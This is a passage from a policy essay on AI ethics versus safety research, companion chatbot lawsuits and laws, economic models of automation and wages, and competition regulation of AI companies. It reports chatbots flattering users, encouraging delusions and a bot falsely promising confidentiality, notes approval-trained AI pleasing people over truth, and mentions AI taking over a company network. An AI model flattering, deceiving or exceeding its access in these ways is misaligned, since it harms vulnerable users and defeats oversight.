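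Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is a better sign of separation. But pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be that close (15.0%).

Co-authorship shows who works together but not who reads or argues with whom, and the study left out preprints and blog posts, where a lot of safety research first appears. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on safety. A language model scored each paper it could read in full on how directly the paper engages with the other field and how far it brings the two fields' concerns together.

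| Mode | Engages with the other field | Combines the two fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Little | Much | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Much | Much | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Much | Little | 32 |

The 95.4% sounds worse than it is, because someone who proves a theorem about fairness measures has no particular reason to discuss rogue AI. Open hostility is also very rare, although ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's whole approach (1.48% against 0.34%). The scoring involves judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh agreed only moderately with the model's scores at first, and more closely after reading its explanations.

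Although AI ethics and AI safety are separate fields, both work on models that nobody can explain, benchmarks that don't measure what they should, weak governance, malicious use, and ways of giving AI systems human values. Their separation does little damage when each field can deal with its own problems, but it is more worrying when a problem spans both. For example, a chatbot may flatter a person who has come to depend on it emotionally. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list emotional over-reliance on AI as an ethics risk, and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, as a safety risk.

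### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend, lover or therapist. Replika and Character.AI were built for this, and many people use ChatGPT in the same way. In November 2026, the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. The Food and Drug Administration has not authorised any chatbot for that purpose.

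| Date | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | DeepMind researchers warn that people may rely too much on chatbots that seem human | Researchers at an AI company |
| December 2022 | A study of Replika users' online posts describes emotional dependence | University health researchers |
| February 2023 | Italy orders Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children | Data protection authority |
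| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son | Family and lawyers |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws a ChatGPT update that flattered people too much | Company, after users complained |
| August 2025 | The parents of a 16-year-old sue OpenAI over his death | Family and lawyers |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to hand over information about companion chatbots | Consumer protection agency |
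| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Company |
| January 2026 | California's first companion chatbot law takes effect | State legislators |
| September 2026 | California adopts a stricter law | State legislators |
| 12 October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy | Company |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | State attorneys general |
| 28 October 2026 | New York bans "unsafe" companion features for under-18s | State legislators |

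Researchers anticipated the problem almost three years before the first of these lawsuits, but they could not make anyone act. Most of the pressure came later, from bereaved parents. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million fine for Replika in Italy. By December 2026, OpenAI was facing 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). They include a case over the death of a 15-year-old, one of three cases that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October.

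The states suing OpenAI mainly accuse it of deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human feeling to make people dependent. Florida had brought a similar case in June, so courts in nine states will consider much the same claims.

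It is hard to establish how much harm the chatbots caused. People often turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and among hundreds of millions of users, some would take their own lives even if chatbots had no effect. In a four-week trial with 981 people in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. In the individual cases, families can point to particular conversations. These cases are evidence that a chatbot can make a crisis worse, but they are weaker evidence of how often that happens.

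Legislators passed the newest laws without waiting for that question to be settled. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes California's second law in detail. The law requires companies to find out every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Companies that admit children must switch off long-term memory of conversations by default, submit to independent audits, and assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. Most of these duties begin in July 2027. New York's law forbids a chatbot to tell a child that it is a real person, to flatter the child or to encourage secrecy. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes a policy analyst, Justine Gluck, who points out that several of the law's terms are vague enough to make enforcement difficult.

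Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, thinks the states are overreacting. Nearly 100 bills could create a patchwork of rules, and age checks and bans may cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose would prefer parental controls, industry standards and narrow safeguards. The think tank that published this analysis gets some of its funding from technology companies, but the worry about losing useful tools is reasonable, especially for teenagers who have nobody else to ask. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are also helping to write the bills and are trying to word them so that some of their key products are exempt.

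Parental controls have problems too. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which ChatGPT sent no warning to two of four linked parent accounts during conversations that testers deliberately made high-risk.

### Who gets to see the conversations

Outside researchers can study companion chatbots by opening an account, pretending to be twelve and recording what happens. Two consumer groups tested Character.AI in a similar way. One chatbot, posing as a therapist, promised that whatever the tester shared would stay between the two of them. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia quoted this promise in bankruptcy court because the company was offering its users' private conversations for sale.

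Tests like these are inexpensive, and lawyers can use them. They show what a chatbot can write to a child, but not how often chatbots write such things to real children or what happens to those children afterwards. Only the companies can find that out. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, which is about 1.2 million of its 800 million users each week. Universities could not have produced this estimate and cannot check how OpenAI arrived at it. Strauss and colleagues' proposal to give researchers access to usage records would help most with harms of this kind, which affect a small share of users but many people in total.

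Regulators have more power than researchers here. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC opened a wider investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026) adds that the agency can formally demand information and that its investigations can end in civil penalties. But an agency usually keeps what it collects confidential, so the evidence may help with one case and never reach researchers.

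Character.AI's records went to auction in its bankruptcy, which the company attributed partly to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). State attorneys general had asked for nine conditions on the use of customers' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of them in the company's standard contract for bidders. An anonymous bidder, using the name Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, then offered $10 million for the platform and the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), 42 attorneys general objected, and the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of the data. On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)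 that the same bidder had won with more than $32 million.

Those chat histories may be the best evidence about children and companion chatbots. Giving them to researchers without the users' consent would break the same promise of privacy as selling them. A court or regulator could instead let approved researchers run their analyses on a secure computer and take away only totals. Statistical agencies have handled tax and health records this way for decades.

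### Discrimination, dependence and accountability

Discrimination is the best covered of the slow-world harms that ethics researchers study. Researchers know how to measure it, laws against it already exist, and 37 federal AI documents discuss it in detail. But good research doesn't guarantee enforcement. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, since employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. Coverage can also shrink. AI usually discriminates without anyone intending it, and in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop pursuing most cases of unintentional discrimination.

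Dependence on chatbots gets serious attention for children but rather little for adults. The strictest parts of the new laws apply only to people under 18. If AI progressed slowly, many adults would end up having consulted the same chatbot every day for twenty years about their marriage, their money and how to vote. Few would think of themselves as victims, and legislators are understandably reluctant to tell adults whom to confide in.

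Accountability is still unsettled. A federal judge in Florida let the first Character.AI case go ahead in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle before any court decided whether the company was liable. The settlement may have been right for the family, but it left no precedent for later cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the San Francisco cases as a test of whether the law can hold a developer responsible. If it can, every later family will be in a stronger position, and companies will have a financial reason to listen to warnings like DeepMind's, although a company found liable can still go bankrupt before it has paid for the damage.

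### Present harms as evidence about later ones

Some safety researchers doubt that ethics research will be of much use once AI is far stronger than it is today. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's survey gives this view some support, because they found attempts to imagine the world after AI matches people at most tasks only in safety papers. In some ethics papers, researchers dismissed worries about loss of control because the systems on sale often didn't work as advertised. That was true of many products in 2022, but the argument is much weaker now that AI has taken over a hardened company network without help.

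The opposite complaint is that talk of extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Extinction warnings have reached powerful people. One was repeated in a speech to the European Parliament, according to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), which examines the unstated assumptions behind such warnings. Research money and researchers' time are limited, so the two concerns compete for them to some extent. But in 2026, at least, fear of future AI doesn't seem to have crowded out political concern about present harm. New York's governor signed the chatbot law while warnings about existential risk were growing, and California and New York have led on legislation about both present harms and future risks.

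Ethics researchers can reply that present harms are the best available evidence about later ones, and the chatbot case mostly supports this. Safety researchers had long suspected that training AI on human approval would reward it for pleasing people over telling the truth. Flattering chatbots showed this happening to real users, with consequences a jury can understand. Legal tools developed for present harms may also work for later ones. Adam's Law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do and requires risk assessments for each new release, so both the definition and the assessments will cover much stronger models without an amendment. The suits against OpenAI include complaints about AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A consumer protection case that began with harm to children now includes a problem that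 safety researchers usually consider theirs.

But California's first law came four years after DeepMind's warning, and most of the second law's duties won't apply until more than five and a half years after the warning. Slow AI progress leaves time for such laws, though some families suffer terribly in the meantime. If progress were fast, companies would have replaced their models many times before the first audit.

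Learning from present harms also requires noticing them, and stronger AI could make that harder. The face recognition errors reported in *Gender Shades* were easy to demonstrate, and companies reduced them, but a system that recognises everyone equally well is also a better tool for tracking everyone. Some ethics researchers had argued by 2019 that accurate face recognition was the greater danger, so the field can anticipate harms when it considers power as well as error. Companion chatbots may develop in a similar way. Today's cause scandals when they say something appalling to a child. A later one might never do so, but might be so patient and entertaining that its users gradually stop seeing their friends, which hardly anyone would sue over. Researchers could look for this effect before release by giving volunteers a new model for several months and comparing them with people who don't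 have it, but they would need a company to lend them the model.

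## Economists and a slow transition

AI ethics researchers look for people whom an AI system has treated badly. Economists study harm that can occur even when a system works perfectly and treats everyone fairly, such as half a town's bookkeepers losing their jobs. They have argued about machines and wages since the early nineteenth century, and some of their models describe quite precisely how a country could get richer while its workers got poorer.

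### How wages can fall while output grows

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all work as a collection of small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, from adding up figures, which takes very little, to walking over rough ground, which takes a great deal. As computers improve, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking, and people still have to do the rest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can.

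The tasks depend on one another. A restaurant with a hundred robot dishwashers and one cook can serve only as many meals as the cook can make. When machines take over some tasks, people move to the remaining ones, where they are the bottleneck, and wages rise. But as fewer tasks remain, people crowd into them, and an extra worker adds less and less.

Take an economy with one unit of labor and *K* units of capital (machines, computers and buildings), where machines can do a share *a* of all tasks. If tasks are moderately hard to substitute for one another, Korinek and Suh's formulas reduce to these:

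- output = 1 ÷ (*a*² ÷ *K* + (1 − *a*)²)
- wage = output² × (1 − *a*)²

They hold until *a* reaches *K* ÷ (*K* + 1), after which further automation changes nothing. With four units of capital, that threshold is 80%.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.51 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
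| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

When 40% of tasks are automated, each machine task gets 10 units of capital and each human task only 1.67 units of labor, so an extra worker is very valuable. At 80%, both kinds of task get 5 units, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. Between 40% and 80%, output doubles and the wage falls by more than half.

Automation also raises the return on machines, so their owners build more of them. With eight units of capital, the wage at 80% automation is 2.78, higher than any wage in the table. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation. Once machines can do everything, the wage is 1 however much capital the economy has, because an employer can always use a machine instead.

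Rising wages would be poor evidence that workers are safe, because wages can fall suddenly. In another case that Korinek and Suh work out, with ten units of capital and tasks that depend more strongly on one another, the wage climbs until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drops by about 85% before they can do 91%.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output and wages rise forever, at about the pace of the past century.
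- **Baseline AGI.** Machines can do everything within 20 years. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that growth eventually settles at 18% a year, while wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete.
- **Aggressive AGI.** The same happens within five years.
- **A bout of automation.** AI takes over many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail that only people can do. Wages collapse, then recover as capital catches up.

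Wages still collapse in a transition that takes twenty years, which would count as fairly slow. A slower pace gives capital more time to catch up, but it can't prevent this if no work remains that only people can do. Societies could reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, or deliberately slow automation. Slowing it would help workers considerably, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its potential output.

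The model leaves out unemployment and unequal ownership of capital, which both matter a lot to real workers. It has a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so higher profits more than make up for the household's lost wages. Most people own far too little capital for that. The model has no unemployment because anyone who loses a task immediately finds another at the going wage.

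### What economists can measure so far

The US economy shows few signs of a collapse in wages. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI has had small and mixed effects on the labor market and small effects on productivity. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is more sceptical. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but a broader measure of productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms used their staff and equipment, grew by only 0.07%.

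Building data centers has had a clearer effect on the economy than using AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model to simulate the US economy with and without the building boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of that paid for imports, which don't add to American output, so the building itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices made people richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total to about 0.6%.

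Furman warns that this is just one model. It also leaves out any productivity gains from AI, though Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". The 0.6% is therefore an estimate of an investment boom's effect on demand, and it is almost no use for predicting what happens when AI can do most office work.

The figures on jobs need similar care. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly one American worker in 800 over the whole period. The economists also estimated that construction employment connected with data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend.

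Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake. The first counts only announced layoffs that the company attributed to AI, so it misses firms that quietly stop hiring. It may also include layoffs caused by weak sales that companies preferred to attribute to AI. The second is an estimate of how far construction has run above trend, and construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. In June, Goldman's own modelling put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects.

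Announced layoffs are also erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so the count probably depends a good deal on what companies choose to say.

AI may be affecting young workers first. One American study found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. Danish researchers found a similar decline but no link between it and firms' adoption of AI, so something else may be responsible.

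The calm may also depend on the economy staying healthy. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a forecast by Goldman's Joseph Briggs that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the transition. In the past, the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady during economic growth but fell sharply in recessions. Briggs expects job losses from AI to follow the same pattern. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the harm can outlast the recession and that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest.

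If Briggs is right, a transition that is slow on average could still come in jumps. A government waiting for clear evidence might first see it during a recession, when tax revenue is falling and nobody can tell which lost jobs would have come back anyway.

### What economists expect

Until recently, most economic research on AI studied existing systems. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) tried to change this in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, which lists nine "Grand Challenges", including income distribution, decision-making power, safety risks and the transition itself. They also ran a conference in September 2025 for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a leading American research organisation. They told the speakers to assume that AI at the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed and to work out what would follow.

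Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarize the resulting volume's sixteen papers in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. Pascual Restrepo shows that labor's share of income could approach zero even if people kept some role in the economy. Ben Jones argues that experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. Economists therefore do better on foresight than most communities, though sixteen papers are a small part of what the profession produces.

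Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked what the wider profession expects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public. Each person gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, first with no assumptions about AI and then for three levels of AI progress by 2030:

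- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert a day.
- **Moderate.** It can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid.** It surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. AI has improved a great deal since the survey closed, so that number is out of date, but the forecasts of what would follow are still useful. These are the median forecasts for 2050 if progress is rapid:

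| | Latest figure in the survey | Economists | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 55% | 54% |
| Labor's share of output | 55.5% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Economists and AI specialists give fairly similar forecasts, except on growth. Their growth forecasts were closer when no pace of AI progress was assumed, at 2.5% a year for economists and 3% for AI specialists. Most of the disagreement is within each group. Karger and colleagues calculated that economists differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it will arrive, so news of stronger models won't settle their disagreement.

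The economists forecast modest growth mainly because new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably, because firms had to rebuild factories and change how people worked. Many also expected an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power to hold growth down.

People who expect much faster growth usually point to research. Unlike electricity, AI might be able to do science and so improve both itself and everything else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, reports that the respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh any drag from demographics or politics.

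The economists' argument is strong for 2030 but harder to accept for 2050 in the rapid scenario, because firms would by then have had twenty years to adopt machines that match people on cost and reliability. Output ends up doubling about every four years in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, compared with every twenty years at the economists' 3.5% annual growth. Regulation or public resistance could explain part of the gap, but some respondents may not have taken the scenario literally.

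The economists were also a good deal more worried than the medians suggest. Karger and colleagues pooled their forecasts for the rapid scenario and found roughly a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labor force by 2050, a lower rate than the United States has ever recorded. The sample may not represent the profession well, since only a small minority of the people invited took part.

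### Extinction and extreme inequality

Economists have also studied outcomes that growth figures don't capture. In 2024 Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, enormous growth can justify a considerable risk. But if each doubling adds half as much as the one before, all the doublings AI could bring would add less than twice as much as the first alone, and even a small risk may be too much. Longer lives would change the calculation, because people who expect AI to cure their diseases stand to gain more than just income.

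This sets out the choice clearly, but it treats society as a single person. A healthy child and a 75-year-old with cancer would accept very different risks, and the people who decide how fast to develop AI may not ask either of them.

*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide from 2026, lists many questions that remain open:

- Under what conditions should AI development stop?
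- How does a race between developers weaken their incentive to work on safety?
- An employer who doesn't know everything an agent might do should, according to a well-known result, offer a simple contract. But the result assumes that no action can do severe harm. What should replace it when the agent is an AI?
- Could AI act like oil in some oil states, giving governments an income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work and so less reason to listen to them?

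The guide suggests that work on catastrophes may be hard to publish, because economists like to study trade-offs and extinction is a corner case that offers none. Publishing such work is probably harder for young researchers than for famous ones. A leading journal published Jones's paper, and the NBER volume discusses how much to invest in AI safety, but a doctoral student may well prefer a topic that is easier to publish, such as youth unemployment.

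Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel took up the other extreme in 2025, arguing that AI could remove a limit on how much the rich end up owning. When machines need workers, each new machine has fewer people to run it as capital accumulates, so returns fall and wages rise. Economists used to give this as a reason the rich would not end up owning everything. Trammell and Patel argued that machines that need no workers can keep earning the same return however many there are. If two families start with equal fortunes that return 10% a year, and one reinvests 80% of the income while the other reinvests 20%, the first will have more than five times as much as the second after thirty years. A family that lived on wages may have nothing. Trammell and Patel favored a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries.

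There are several objections:

- People may keep paying for human work even when machines could do it. Korinek and Suh found that enough jobs of this kind could keep wages growing. But nobody knows how many people would pay extra for a human accountant.
- Inequality may matter less if everyone gets richer. Economists in the survey did expect this, but a 24% rise in median income over 27 years is modest for a world with such capable machines.
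- A tax on capital could come too early. As long as some tasks still need people, more capital raises wages, so discouraging investment would hurt workers. Owners may also move their capital abroad.
- The forecast assumes that property rights survive decades of upheaval. After an AI takeover or a coup, it would hardly matter who had owned the shares.

The third objection is the most useful to a government because it concerns timing. A tax that would harm workers while capital and labor still complement each other could later become workers' main source of support, so someone would have to judge when that change had happened.

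### Who could act

Economists can't set taxes or pay benefits. The NBER volume doesn't even recommend policies, because the NBER's rules forbid it. In the United States, Congress sets taxes and most benefits, the Department of Labor funds retraining, and state agencies pay unemployment insurance. The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates when people lose their jobs, but this helps only if employers still want workers rather than cheaper machines.

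At least one retraining program has worked well. Trade Adjustment Assistance helped Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Research that Karger and colleagues cite found that it shortened unemployment by almost four months on average, raised people's total earnings by over $18,000 and paid for itself. But Congress let the program's authority to accept new workers lapse in July 2022.

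Retraining was also the most popular of six policies in the survey, with support from 71.8% of economists. They gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. If AI progress were rapid, they expected retraining to return about 2.8 million people to the labor force by 2030, just over a quarter of the 10 million jobs they expected AI to eliminate by 2050. Several doubted that any labor policy could keep pace with automation. Only 37.4% of the economists supported paying every adult $1,000 a month, and 13.7% supported a guaranteed government job, which most of the public wanted.

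Funding is another difficulty. In the survey, payroll taxes would pay for both retraining and better unemployment insurance, but these taxes bring in less when wages fall. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have argued that governments should preserve their ability to pay for a response, according to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*. Korinek and Anthropic have each published frameworks that match the response to the size of the disruption, with measures ranging from training grants to public investment funds.

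A government plan for a large fall in the demand for labor would need funding that doesn't depend on high wages and a way to detect when the fall had begun. Unemployment insurance, the main existing program, has neither. Federal law extends benefits automatically in states where unemployment is high and rising, but people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so millions could leave work permanently without triggering the extension. In the survey's rapid scenario, economists expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall by more than seven percentage points by 2050, while unemployment reached only 6%.

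Congress can act quickly when it sees an emergency. Within weeks of the first lockdowns in March 2020, it voted to send most adults $1,200 and add $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Some respondents in the survey thought that little would happen soon because AI had not yet caused enough disruption, and many expected rapid progress to make new laws more likely. If they are right, workers may get less help in a slow transition than in a fast one, which is the opposite of what people who leave slow transitions to others expect.

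| Test | Economists | Congress and labor agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yes, with regular measurements | Some, though few federal AI documents mention inequality or job quality |
| Mandate | To advise | Yes |
| Means | Data and models | Yes, but partly from taxes on wages |
| Incentive | Good for measuring present effects, weaker for studying catastrophes | Strong in a visible crisis, weak in a gradual decline |
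| Foresight | Growing since 2025 | Main programs assume that the jobs will come back |

The Congressional Budget Office is one of the few links between the two columns, because it employs economists and tells Congress what each bill would cost. It projects that about 62% of adults will be in the labor force in 2050, while the median economist in the survey expected 58.3% even without assuming rapid progress. The difference is about ten million people. If the office also published a forecast for rapid AI progress, Congress could see how much payroll tax it stood to lose and how much more it might have to pay in benefits, in time to find the money.

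## Competition regulators and the power of AI companies

A government that replaced every lost wage would still have to deal with the companies that owned the machines. Competition authorities have long experience restraining powerful companies. They can block mergers, impose very large fines and, in extreme cases, have a company broken up. Only one of 684 federal AI documents covers concentrated power in detail, but that count excludes general competition law, so these authorities may be filling some of the gap.

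### What competition law covers

In most countries competition law deals with mergers, abuse of a dominant position and agreements between rivals. In a country with four AI companies, the competition authority can stop the largest from buying the second largest or from paying phone makers to leave rival assistants off their phones. It can also fine all four if they agree on the price of a subscription. But if the largest wins 90% of the customers by building a much better model, it has probably done nothing illegal. American and European law both allow a company to dominate a market by fair means.

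Competition authorities mostly judge conduct by its effect on prices, quality, innovation and choice. They don't usually consider whether a ministry could still function if a company withdrew its models, or whether its chief executive can easily get a law changed. Senator John Sherman, who gave his name to the US antitrust law of 1890, compared monopolists to kings, but since the late 1970s American courts have concentrated on harm to consumers. They also protect lobbying from antitrust claims. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not broken antitrust law by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers.

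Legislators can tell authorities to consider political influence, as Britain has done for the media. Ministers there can order a review of whether a merger would give one owner too much influence over the news. During such a review in 2018, 21st Century Fox offered to give up Sky News so that it could buy the rest of Sky. Parliament has not created a similar test for AI assistants, though people increasingly ask them about the news.

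### Cloud companies and the developers they fund

Training a leading model takes more computing power than most AI developers can afford, so several have formed partnerships with cloud companies. In January 2024 the FTC, which enforces both competition and consumer protection law, began studying three of these partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. All three also develop their own AI, so Google, for example, competes with Anthropic while investing in it.

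The study ended in January 2025 with an FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to Tech Monitor, the report's main concerns are that the partnerships might leave other developers short of computing power and engineers, that exclusive terms make it hard for the AI partners to switch to another cloud, and that the cloud companies may learn their partners' technical and business secrets.

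The FTC used its power to demand confidential information, but its staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, so the study produced facts and warnings but no order against any company. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson partly dissented from the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) and became the FTC's chairman three days later. In September 2026, the FTC confirmed a separate, broader investigation of AI companies.

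Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a possible merger. It asked for comments on 8 December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's directors dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman. On 5 March 2025, it decided that it could not investigate further (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*).

The decision depended on whether Microsoft's control over OpenAI had increased. British merger law recognises three levels of control, according to the law firm Macfarlanes: material influence over a company's policy, control in practice, and legal control. The CMA can review a deal only if an investor acquires one of these or moves up from one to the next. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but found no move up to control in practice.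 The usual time limit for a merger review is four months, so the CMA was years too late to review the influence Microsoft had acquired in 2019.

The CMA closed its case on the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership without deciding whether the partnership harms competition. Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* quotes a statement in which the CMA makes this point itself. One of the most important relationships in AI had fallen outside merger law because it grew gradually, though the CMA could open a new case if Microsoft gained more control.

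### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

The European Commission has gone further, in a case against Meta for abuse of dominance. Meta had changed WhatsApp's terms to bar other companies' AI assistants, which left users with only Meta's own. The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommissionen pålægger Meta at åbne for konkurrerende AI-assistenter* (2026). Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, thought the fee was too high for them to sustain.

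On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp while the investigation continues. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order can last until June 2029 and that Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it doesn't comply. Meta said it would appeal. In October the Commission published the full decision, which, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, rejects Meta's claims that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. The main investigation was still open then.

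Six months is very fast for a competition case. The Commission's case about Google's shopping service began in 2010, led to a fine in 2017 and stayed in the courts until 2024. Ribera said the Commission acted sooner this time because competition in fast-moving markets "can be lost long before a final decision is adopted" (*EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents*, The Irish Times, 2026).

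The order stops Meta from using its hold on messaging to win the market for assistants. It does much less to limit the power of AI companies as a group. Meta complained that the order gives OpenAI and other very large companies free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. That complaint is self-interested, but a market can be open to competition and still consist entirely of very large companies.

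### The proposal for agreed limits

Competition authorities want rivals to compete, but competition can make AI companies less careful. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of Amodei's proposals, to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic planned to give them desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

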